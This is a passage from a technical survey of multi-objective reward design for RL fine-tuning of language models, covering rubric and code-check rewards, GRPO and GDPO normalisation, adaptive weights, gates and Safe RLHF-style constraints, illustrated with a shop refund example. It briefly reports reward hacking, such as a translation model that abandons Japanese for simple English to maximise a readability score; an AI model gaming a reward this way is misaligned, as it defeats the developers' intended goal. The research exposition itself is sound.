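Weng and colleagues first tested the reward without any training, by using it to rank answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They held $\alpha$ at 1 and tried two graders, Qwen3.5-35B and the weaker Qwen3-30B. The table gives the overall score and the score on the part of the benchmark that covers precise instructions:

| Parts of the reward | Stronger grader, overall | Stronger grader, precise instructions | Weaker grader, overall | Weaker grader, precise instructions |
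|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 80.0 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 34.4 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 54.4 | 72.2 | 41.7 |
| Rubric and overall quality | 84.7 | 68.3 | 76.5 | 44.2 |
| All three | 85.1 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 53.8 |

With the stronger grader, overall quality alone did better than the rubric alone, and combining them did much better than either. With the weaker grader, the rubric alone did better than overall quality alone, probably because GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, which gave the weak grader a stronger model's criteria for a good answer. The full reward doesn't depend heavily on GPT-5, though. When an open-weight model wrote the rubrics instead, the score fell from 77.0 to 75.0 with the rubric alone, but only from 85.1 to 84.5 with all three parts.

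Some of the gain from adding overall quality to the rubric may come from averaging alone. Averaging two noisy judgements is usually better than relying on one, and a second score can separate good answers that tie when marked out of 10. Averaging two overall scores would have tested this, but the paper did not try it. Code checks added only 0.4 points overall with the stronger grader, since they can help only on prompts with something code can check. On precise instructions, they added 2.7 points with the stronger grader and 9.6 with the weaker one.

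The controlled training runs all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and differed only in the reward. One run used Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on preference data. IFEval and IFBench measure whether answers follow instructions that code can check, and WritingBench uses a language model to score writing.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
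|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall quality | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| All three | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Adding overall quality to the rubric raised the score by 0.6 points here, compared with 7.7 in the ranking test, perhaps partly because the weight on overall quality falls to zero during training. Adding code checks raised the average by 2.1 points, but two of the three tests in that average consist of instructions that code can check, which favours this component.

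The combined reward led Skywork by 5.7 points on average but by only 0.6 on WritingBench, so nearly all of Skywork's deficit came from instruction following. The training settings may also have put Skywork at a disadvantage, since Weng and colleagues chose them for rewards between 0 and 1 and Skywork's scores have no fixed range. On RewardBench 2, which involves no training, Skywork scored 84.1, only a point behind. I would not conclude from these results that learned preferences are obsolete.

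To test how code affects the reliability of the reward, the team took 100 prompts with 16 answers each and scored every answer ten times. Adding code to the reward raised the share of cases in which the top-ranked answer satisfied all the checkers from 48.0% to 69.5%. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the reward then included the same checkers that define success here. The grader's marks also vary between runs, so an answer's advantage can change sign, and training would then reinforce the answer on one run and discourage it on another. Adding code cut the rate of these sign changes from 18.6% to 11.8%.

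Three non-expert annotators also compared the fully trained policy with the starting policy on 150 prompts. The majority preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of cases and the starting policy's in 9%, and the rest were ties. Because the comparison was with the policy before this training, it can't show whether people would notice the difference between one reward and another.

### When the parts disagree

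This reward doesn't use human preferences directly. The same language model gives the overall score and applies the rubric, so a bias towards long answers, for instance, could raise both scores at once. The checkers test only surface features of the text. For example, the paper's sample checker for the instruction to use numbered steps passes any answer with at least one numbered line.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't resolve severe disagreement between its parts. In the refund example, suppose B runs to 85 words, only five over the limit. It then fails one of its two checkers, and its code score drops to 0.5. At the start of training, B's reward is 0.71 and A's is 0.74, so the forbidden refund ranks first. By the end, A ranks last, but B, still at 0.71, ranks below the rude answer C, at 0.75.

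This happens because the checkers together count as much as the whole rubric. An answer that fails one of the two checkers loses half of its code score, and an answer that fails the refund criterion loses half of its rubric score, because that criterion has 3 of the 6 points of weight. Five extra words therefore lower the reward as much as promising the refund does. Raising the weight of the refund criterion would help, but it already has the maximum weight of 3.

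### Adding checks to a learned preference score

A team that already has a preference reward model could keep it and add checks for what it misses. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this with the same kind of weighted sum as Rule Based Rewards, but the added terms are two kinds of correctness check, and a language model selects which ones to run for each prompt. To check factual accuracy, the system finds the claims on which two answers differ and gathers evidence only about those, which takes much less work than checking every claim. To check constraints such as length or format, it writes and runs Python code.

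With every weight set to 1, the system picked the better of two answers 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for its reward model alone. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary conversation, because the test data focused on facts and constraints, where preference models are known to be weak. The gain seems to come from the checks themselves and not just from consulting a second model. When Peng and colleagues replaced both checks with a plain score from the same language model, accuracy on the constraint test fell from 75.5% to 58.8%.

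They also used a cheaper version of the system to choose DPO pairs from a policy's own answers. The resulting model scored 58.2 on IFEval, compared with 52.7 when the reward model alone chose the pairs. In the shop example, however, equal weights would still favour A, the warm promise of a refund, because adding the original preference and constraint scores gives 3 for A, 2.5 for B and 1 for C.

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the next system from much the same team, drops the preference score and combines code with a grader that reasons before it answers. Code checks whether an answer meets all the constraints on length, format and keywords, and the grader checks whether it meets all the others, such as those on style. The reward for GRPO training is the average of the two verdicts, so every answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Training raised the IFEval score of Tulu 3 SFT, an open model,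 from 68.4% to 84.5%.

Both verdicts were necessary. With code checks alone, the model scored only 74.7% on IFEval, and its score on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, fell from 63% to 59%. The full method scored 72% on CFBench. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed judgement, so code checks alone did not reward the model for following most of them.

The effect of the missing preference signal is visible in tests of general quality. The finished Tulu 3 model has the same starting point as the VerIF model, but its developers trained it on about 271,000 preference pairs and some code-checked rewards. The VerIF model scored higher on IFEval (84.5% against 79.7%) but much lower on AlpacaEval (22.0% against 39.9%). A model can follow every instruction and still write answers that people, or at least the graders used in their place, rate as mediocre.

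### A new rubric for each pair

Weng and colleagues fix the rubric before the policy has written anything, whereas Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, create it once there are two answers to compare. A language model lists the differences between the answers and, following general guidelines, writes weighted criteria about those differences. It then scores the pair on each criterion from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (the first answer is much better), and the weighted average is the result for the pair.

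The criteria for comparing A with B might be respect for the 30-day limit, with a weight of 3, and warmth, with a weight of 1. If A scored −2 and 1 on these, its weighted average would be −1.25. Code checks are added separately, either as an extra term in the reward or as a gate.

Comparing every pair of answers would take a lot of computation, so training picks one answer at random from each group and compares the others with it. For eight answers, this reduces the number of comparisons from 28 to 7. About 2,000 pairs labelled with human preferences guide an automated search for better guidelines, but the judging model itself is not trained. Jia and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on four reward-model benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and consistent gains when the system replaced a learned reward model in training.

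A rubric about the actual differences between two close answers should separate them better, but it means that answers in the same group are scored on different criteria. If A is the reference, B's rubric might be about the refund and warmth, while C's might be about the refund and blame, and training would treat the two scores as if they were on the same scale. A fixed rubric avoids this, but it may not cover the difference that matters. Weng and colleagues discuss the contrast but don't test the two designs against each other.

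### Combining signals in the batch or the loss

Training can combine different signals without merging them into one reward. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts three kinds of example into one GRPO batch, each with its own reward. For maths and coding problems, a checker supplies the reward. For preference data, the policy scores a set of answers and earns a reward according to how well its ranking matches the recorded one. For open-ended instructions, the policy writes eight answers and scores them itself, and those scores are the rewards.

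The reward for judging is Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the annotators ranked the refund answers A, B, C and the policy ranks them B, A, C, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the reward is 1/3. For the first 100 steps, the batch excludes open-ended instructions so that the policy learns to judge before it relies on its own scores.

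Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on maths tests, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 for GRPO with a separate reward model. The AlpacaEval gain is modest, since the starting model already scored 41.6. Preference data was essential for judging. The policy scored 62.4 on RewardBench without it, and about 85 when the training mixture included it. The paper's headline AlpacaEval and RewardBench results come from different models. The version that scored 85.15 on RewardBench was trained without open-ended instructions and scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval.

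This design would suit the shop poorly. Each example has only one kind of reward, so the 30-day limit and the annotators' preference for warmth never both affect the reward for the same answer. If the preference data rank A first, the policy learns to give such answers high scores, which are then used as its reward for writing them.

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, combine the signals one step later, in the loss. (A later version appeared as *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, 2025).) They keep a DPO-style preference objective $L_{\text{pref}}$ and add a term for auxiliary rewards, which can come from any function that returns a number, including a checker. Up to constants, training maximises

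$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{\lambda \hat{A}(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

In this method, the advantage $\hat{A}$ is the answer's auxiliary reward minus the reward that a small added network predicts for the prompt. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply the method favours answers with higher rewards, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the whole term. Training uses only answers from the existing dataset, so it doesn't need to sample new ones.

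Suppose the shop gives an auxiliary reward of 1 to answers that respect the refund limit and 0 to the rest. With $\lambda = 5$, a value the paper uses, B gets about 148 times as much weight as A in the second term. But the weights are never negative, so the second term never directly lowers A's probability, while the preference term raises it.

The experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The auxiliary rewards favoured safe answers and a reading level suitable for school pupils. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, adding these rewards reduced the share of answers above a ninth-grade reading level from 35.7% with KTO alone to 24.4%, and a GPT-4 judge rated overall quality about the same. The improvement in safety was within the margin of error. Without the preference term, only 12.5% of answers were above that reading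 level and safety also improved, but the quality score fell from 44.4 to 30.6. Badrinath and colleagues say that finding weights that work well for every objective at once remains difficult.

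## Weights and scales when scores are added

Most of the combined rewards so far are sums, so their designers had to decide how many preference points to deduct for a broken rule. OpenAI learned its weights from ranked answers, and AutoRule multiplied its rule score by 10. A developer who adds scores without weighting them makes the same decision by accident, because a score that varies widely between answers has more influence than one that varies little.

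### Adding the refund scores

Adding the shop's scores for preference, rule and constraint gives A 4, B 3.5 and C 1, so the forbidden refund ranks first. A and B both follow the rule about blame, so they differ only on preference, where A leads by 1.5, and on the constraint, where B leads by 1. B overtakes A if the shop gives the constraint a weight above 1.5. As with OpenAI's fitted weights, this threshold depends on the reward model's units.

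A common remedy is to standardise each column first, by subtracting its mean over the sampled answers and dividing by its standard deviation:

| Answer | Preference | Rule | Constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warmly promises the refund | 1.00 | 0.58 | −1.15 | 0.42 |
| B: declines kindly | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| C: declines and blames the customer | −1.00 | −1.15 | 0.58 | −1.58 |

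The totals come from unrounded values and use the sample standard deviation. Using the population standard deviation, as the earlier GRPO examples did, would multiply every number by 1.22 and leave the order unchanged. B now has the highest total with equal weights. But A's total is still positive, so training on these totals would also reinforce the forbidden refund, though less strongly than B.

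B's lead also depends on which other answers the policy wrote. For the comparison between A and B, standardising is equivalent to weighting the constraint by the standard deviation of the preference scores divided by that of the constraint scores. In this group the implied weight is 2.6, well above the 1.5 at which A and B tie. Suppose the policy had replaced C with D, a curt answer that promises the refund, blames nobody and has a preference score of 2. The preference scores would be closer together, and the implied weight would fall to 1.32. The totals would be 0.51 for A, 0.28 for B and −0.80 for D, so A would win even though neither A nor B had changed. If the group contained only A and B, the implied weight would be exactly 1.5 and they would tie.

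### When one reward varies more than another

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using a plain sum of one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more and came to dominate. One Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. In a published example it replied with a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

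Over the whole test set, that model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Standardising each reward separately raised this to 68.8%. The plain sum did less harm with two other models, whose translations were preferred to those of their untrained versions 66.0% and 53.0% of the time. Separate standardisation raised these rates to 76.8% and 88.8%.

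The paper also proves that in a very large group with uncorrelated rewards, a reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total, which is why the more variable reward dominates. After each reward is standardised separately, $K$ uncorrelated rewards all have the same correlation, $1/\sqrt{K}$. Correlated rewards don't share influence so evenly. In the original refund group, answers that do well on the constraint tend to do badly on the other two scores, and standardising only raises the constraint's correlation with the total from −0.63 to −0.26.

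### What GRPO loses when it normalises a sum

GRPO standardises rewards only after adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this order discards information. For example, two answers might each be scored on two pass-or-fail tests, with a reward of 1 for each pass. If the first answer passes neither test and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

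Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or GDPO, standardises each reward $r_k$ within the group, adds the weighted results, and then standardises the sums across the whole training batch:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{A - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

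Before the batch step, the second answer's advantage is 0.71 if it passes one test and 1.41 if it passes both. The batch step preserves that ratio because it divides the advantages for every prompt by the same number. It is meant to stop the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

GDPO still loses the size of the gap within each reward. With two answers, it records only which one did better on each score, so a preference lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1.5. This is why A and B tie when they are the only answers. With equal weights, GDPO also can't separate three answers with equal totals when one reward gives them 1, 1 and 0 and the other gives 0, 0 and 1, although Liu and colleagues suggest it can. The two rewards' standardised scores are opposites, so they cancel when added.

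### Results with separate normalisation

The main test was tool calling, in which a model has to select the right software functions and fill in their parameters. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the calls with a reference. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, with the trained models' scores averaged over five runs:

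| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the 3B model, the gains over GRPO were smaller: 39.2% to 40.9% on accuracy and 81.6% to 82.2% on format.

The 0% is surprising, because skipping the division seems an obvious way to keep the difference between totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. The correctness reward's range, which is six times that of the format reward, may also contribute. When all the answers to a prompt are equally correct and only their format differs, GRPO's division enlarges the small format difference to the same scale as differences in correctness. Without the division, those prompts have little effect compared with prompts where correctness varies. But in the translation experiments,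 Dr. GRPO, which also skips the division, did better than GRPO with all three models, though worse than separate standardisation.

Two other teams have compared GDPO with a plain sum and got very different results. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a 3B model to caption images, with rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. With GDPO, the model scored 52.0 on DCScore, a test of whether captions are correct and complete. With a plain sum, it scored 38.0, below the untrained model's 43.3, and its captions were less than half as long.

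Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with seven rewards in *CorrGRPO*. GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other on average at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7B. Many of those rewards rise together, because code must compile before it can run and must run before it can pass its tests. Normalising each reward separately may help less here than when rewards conflict, although Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

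CorrGRPO keeps the plain sum and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, whose square is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. In the refund example, the variance of the preference score alone equals 87% of that sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, so a reward with a wide range no longer dominates the divisor. This raised average coding scores by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO.

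CorrGRPO can't fix the refund ranking, however, because it divides the scores of all answers in a group by the same number, so A would still come first. The method changes how much each prompt counts in training, but the developer's weights still set the priorities.

### Why a smaller weight may not change the priority

Those weights may not have the effect a developer expects. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on competition maths, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. In training runs on a smaller model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined.

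Lowering the weight on length clearly loosened the limit only at a weight of 0.25. With GDPO, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by only 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. With GRPO, the changes were 0.4 and 0.2 points.

The formulas suggest part of the reason. On a hard problem, every sampled answer may be wrong, in which case they all get the same correctness reward and their total rewards differ only because of length. GRPO's division then cancels the length weight, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO applies its weights after standardising, so a smaller weight weakens the push towards short answers, but there is still no correctness signal on that prompt to counter it.

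Paying the length reward only for correct answers removes this push, since every answer in an all-wrong group then scores zero. It is a simple form of gate, and it worked better than changing the weights:

| Length reward | Training | AIME accuracy | Over-length answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Paid for any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Paid for any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
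| Paid only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Paid only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose by 4.6 points, overtaking the starting policy's. AIME has only 30 questions, so this is between one and two more correct answers. On the other four maths benchmarks, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9. However, about one in eight AIME answers now exceeded the length limit, which would be unacceptable if the limit were strict. The condition also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

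### Fixed reference statistics

Swapping C for D changed the winner because the shop had computed its standard deviations from the sampled group. Sparrow avoided this by using running averages from training, but those shift as the policy changes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, argue that the shifts are largest early in training and make the policy oscillate. Their system, a medical assistant at Alibaba, combines preference scores with rubrics and simple rules. Before reinforcement learning starts, the fine-tuned model answers a set of validation prompts. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward on those answers then stay fixed throughout training:

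$$\tilde{r}_k = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

The clipping limits the effect of extreme scores (the paper's example is $\delta = 5$). Suppose the shop's starting policy breaks the refund limit in half of its answers, so the constraint's standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose also that the preference scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1.5. The implied weight on the constraint is then 3 in every group, and B beats A whether the third answer is C or D.

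The fixed statistics can become outdated. With these figures, any preference score above 9 becomes 5, so if training pushed every answer past 9, they would all get the same preference reward. Fixing the statistics makes the scales consistent, but the adjusted total still goes into ordinary GRPO, which gives totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages. GDPO addresses this second problem.

Xu and colleagues then compared two ways of adjusting the weights on top of the fixed statistics. The first kept changing them so that every reward contributed equally to the total. This caused a cycle: formatting improved quickly, so its weight fell, the model lost the ability to format, and the weight rose again. Meanwhile, the increased weight on medical reasoning mostly amplified noise, because the model wasn't yet good enough to learn from that reward.

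The second scheme multiplies each base weight by three factors. One grows as a reward falls further below its target, another grows when the model seems likely to fail on that reward, and the third reduces the weight of rewards that correlate with others. In a blind comparison on 100 hard medical cases, senior physicians preferred the second scheme's answer in 32 cases and the equal-contribution answer in 15, with 53 ties. Severe errors fell from 21 to 9. Both schemes used the fixed statistics, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

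The correlation factor would be risky for the shop because it uses the absolute value of each correlation, and so treats a reward that opposes the others the same as one that duplicates them. If A, B and C were the whole batch, the constraint would lose 58% of its weight, mostly because it is negatively correlated with the preference score, which is why the shop needs it.

### Weights that follow the lagging criteria

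*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics. A policy soon satisfies easy criteria such as fluency, but fixed weights keep rewarding small improvements on them. In one example, the prompt asked for first-person role play, and a polished answer ranked highly even though it wasn't in the first person.

For each group of answers, the method first calculates rewards with the base weights. It then estimates how fully the group satisfies each criterion, $P_k$, as an average score between 0 and 1 in which answers with higher rewards count for more. The new weight is

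$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{base}}\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

The weights are then rescaled to keep their original total. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2. If two criteria start with equal weights and the group satisfies them to degrees of 0.9 and 0.4, their shares of the total weight become about 3% and 97%.

Across three models, the better of two Focal Reward versions beat the best fixed weights on all six benchmarks, with average gains of 1.38 to 2.50 points. The improvement came mainly on initially hard criteria, which the method is designed to improve. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on these criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the rate on easy ones fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Answers were also about 20% shorter.

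The weights seem to need continual updating. On that model's four general benchmarks, Focal Reward averaged 48.62. Calculating the adjusted weights once and freezing them lowered the average to 46.04, no better than the 46.15 for equal weights. Estimating $P_k$ from all answers equally, instead of favouring the high-scoring ones, also lost most of the gain, with an average of 46.70.

Focal Reward suits qualities that a developer wants to improve together, but it suits the refund limit much less well. Suppose a group of answers satisfies the limit at 0.9 and the criterion "offers a useful next step" at 0.4. With 97% of the weight on the next step, an answer that promises the forbidden refund and suggests a next step would easily outscore one that declines without a suggestion. The limit regains weight only when violations become common among the high-scoring answers. The shop would do better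 to keep the limit's weight fixed and let the other weights adapt.

Some criteria lag because the policy can't yet satisfy them at all, and raising their weight may only add noise, as in the medical experiments. *ODRPO* (2026) addresses this for graded scores by treating each score level as a separate pass-or-fail threshold, weighted by $4\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the share of answers that reach the level. The weight is highest when half the answers pass and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead adjusts the weights on GDPO's standardised advantages according to how far the policy has mastered each reward. It reduces to GDPO when the strength of that adjustment is set to zero.

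### The cost of standardising

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges differences that don't matter, which is why Weng and colleagues skipped it. Suppose a grader's ratings of three equally good refusals differ by at most 0.02. That difference would have almost no effect in a plain sum, but under GDPO it counts as much as any other reward, so the model is trained on the grader's noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. When rewards on a prompt barely vary, dividing by the standard deviation gives the error in the training update a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound, other things being equal.

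Making the noisy reward smaller doesn't necessarily help. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language model agents received a small additional reward for prediction during GRPO training. While that reward caused most of the variation in the pooled scores, its coefficient cancelled out of the advantages. Training collapsed at every weight tested across a tenfold range. GDPO also cancels coefficients that a developer builds into the reward. To make a style score count for a tenth as much as correctness, the developer has to set its weight $w_k$ to 0.1, because multiplying the score by 0.1 before standardising changes nothing.

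Giving standardised rewards equal weight can also dilute the most important one. With five uncorrelated rewards, correctness would account for only a fifth of the variance in the combined advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, attributes the failure of a GDPO run with five rewards to this dilution. Three variants also failed to beat a baseline that used a single combined reward, in which the secondary rewards depended on correctness. One of the three ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO, but their advice to make secondary rewards conditional on correctness is consistent with Liu and colleagues' maths results.

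Developers may still have reason to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the variance of the rewards on a prompt indicates how sharply the policy gradient changes there, so the division acts as an adaptive step size. In its maths experiments, the division helped most in the middle of training, when rewards varied moderately. Noisy gradients could reduce the benefit early on, and the benefit stopped growing late in training.

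For a rare violation, the right choice depends on how much the developer trusts the check. Suppose the shop samples 64 answers and its checker flags one for promising a refund. Standardising the constraint score gives that answer −7.9 and each of the others 0.13. If the flag is correct, this is a strong and useful correction. If the checker has wrongly flagged "I'm sorry we can't offer a refund", training will strongly discourage a good answer. *ODRPO* gives a test that 63 of 64 answers pass a weight of 0.06, which would shrink the −7.9 to about −0.5. That would reduce the effect of a false alarm, but it would weaken the correction for a real violation just as much.

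## Gates, vetoes and constrained optimisation

Under all these weighting schemes, a large enough lead on one score can make up for a failure on another. But the shop wants the best answer among those that respect its 30-day limit. A gate builds this priority into the reward by withholding some or all of it unless an answer meets a condition. A gate that withholds the whole reward acts as a veto.

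### Multiplying by the constraint

The simplest gate is a multiplication. The shop adds the preference and rule scores, then multiplies the total by the constraint score:

| Answer | Preference plus rule | Constraint | Gated reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warmly promises the refund | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| B: declines kindly | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| C: declines and blames the customer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.71 |

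Training now reinforces only B, and the shop didn't have to decide how many preference points to deduct for a forbidden refund. But A and C get the same reward, although A gives away money and C is merely rude.

The gate also relies on zero being the lowest possible score. Preference scores have no natural zero, so the shop could just as well subtract 3 from all of them. The totals then become 1, −0.5 and −3, and the gate turns them into 0, −0.5 and −3. The forbidden refund now ranks first, with an advantage of 0.89 against 0.51 for B. A violation therefore has to score lower than any compliant answer can. The shop could rescale the other scores to between 0 and 1 and give every violation −1, which would also separate A from C.

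A harder problem arises when every sampled answer fails. All the rewards are then equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If the policy breaks the limit 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight will contain only violations. At 99%, 92% will. An ungated sum would still rank those answers, but mostly by warmth, so training would make the answers warmer while they still granted forbidden refunds. The shop could sample more answers per prompt, or fine-tune on compliant examples first, as Mu and colleagues did. Gates work best on a policy that already succeeds fairly often. For example, GDPO gave its length reward only to correct answers, and the model it trained could already solve about half of the AIME problems.

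### A limit on the average

Instead of vetoing individual answers, a developer can state how often violations may occur and let training find the weight. With the KL penalty from earlier, the problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $c$ is a cost and $d$ is the limit. For the shop, $c$ is 1 if an answer promises a forbidden refund and 0 otherwise, so $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is the violation rate. The usual method, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, replaces the reward with $r - \lambda(c - d)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that changes during training:

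$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big)$$

The penalty grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks when they fall below it, at a speed set by $\eta$.

Suppose the shop allows violations in 5% of answers and uses only the preference score as its reward, with $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 2$ and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability. With no penalty, the best policy chooses A 79% of the time. The first update raises the multiplier $\lambda$ to 1.47, which lowers A's share to 46%, and the second raises it to 2.29, which lowers the share to 27%. The multiplier settles at 4.24, where A's share is 5%. A limit of 1% would need a multiplier of 5.89, and no finite multiplier would eliminate A entirely. These figures assume that the policy reaches its optimum between updates. In practice, training changes the policy and the multiplier together,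 and the multiplier can overshoot.

The shop can set the limit in units it understands, which is an advantage over a fixed weight. If the shop switches to a reward model with a different scale, the multiplier adjusts.

Either helpfulness or safety can serve as the constraint. In one experiment, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximised safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness. On about 74,000 training examples, the shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to less than 0.001, while the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The policy also met the minimum on the test set. Learned reward models supplied both scores, so the optimisation worked, but whether people would find the answers safer remains untested.

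The approach limits only the average, so it doesn't protect every answer. If 5% of late requests come from customers who threaten legal action, the policy could promise a refund to all of them and nobody else, and still meet the 5% limit.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

Learned costs make this weakness worse. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constrained optimisation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked whether each answer was free of 14 kinds of harm. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and harm labels trained a cost model, in which zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

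Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, human evaluators found its answers more helpful and less harmful. Adjusting the weight on the harm score during training also balanced the two goals better than keeping it fixed.

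Safe answers have negative costs in this system, so they can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the limit on average cost even though the second answer is harmful.

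Peng and colleagues solve this by counting negative costs as zero, which raises the average to 2.5. During training, safe answers then affect the policy only through their reward, while harmful ones also incur the cost penalty. They tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint made the model no safer, but the new version reduced the number of unsafe answers. This would change nothing for the shop, because its costs are never negative. The shop would need a stricter limit, or separate limits for different groups of customers.

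*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other variants that change the safety limit. HC-RLHF requires it to hold with high confidence, and RAD applies it to the whole distribution of costs instead of just the mean.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for a different purpose. When a reward combines several models, pushing any one score too high can make the answers worse. Their method keeps the policy close to its starting point while bringing each score to a target, beyond which higher scores no longer mean better answers. The multipliers can range from −1 to 1, so a score that overshoots its target starts to count against the answer. Finding the targets takes a lot of work. In its version of the method, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) first trained policies without a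 KL penalty and compared their scores with those of a more trusted model. A target on preference alone wouldn't protect the refund limit either. For example, the shop would get an average preference score of 2 from a policy that gives answer A a third of the time and B otherwise.

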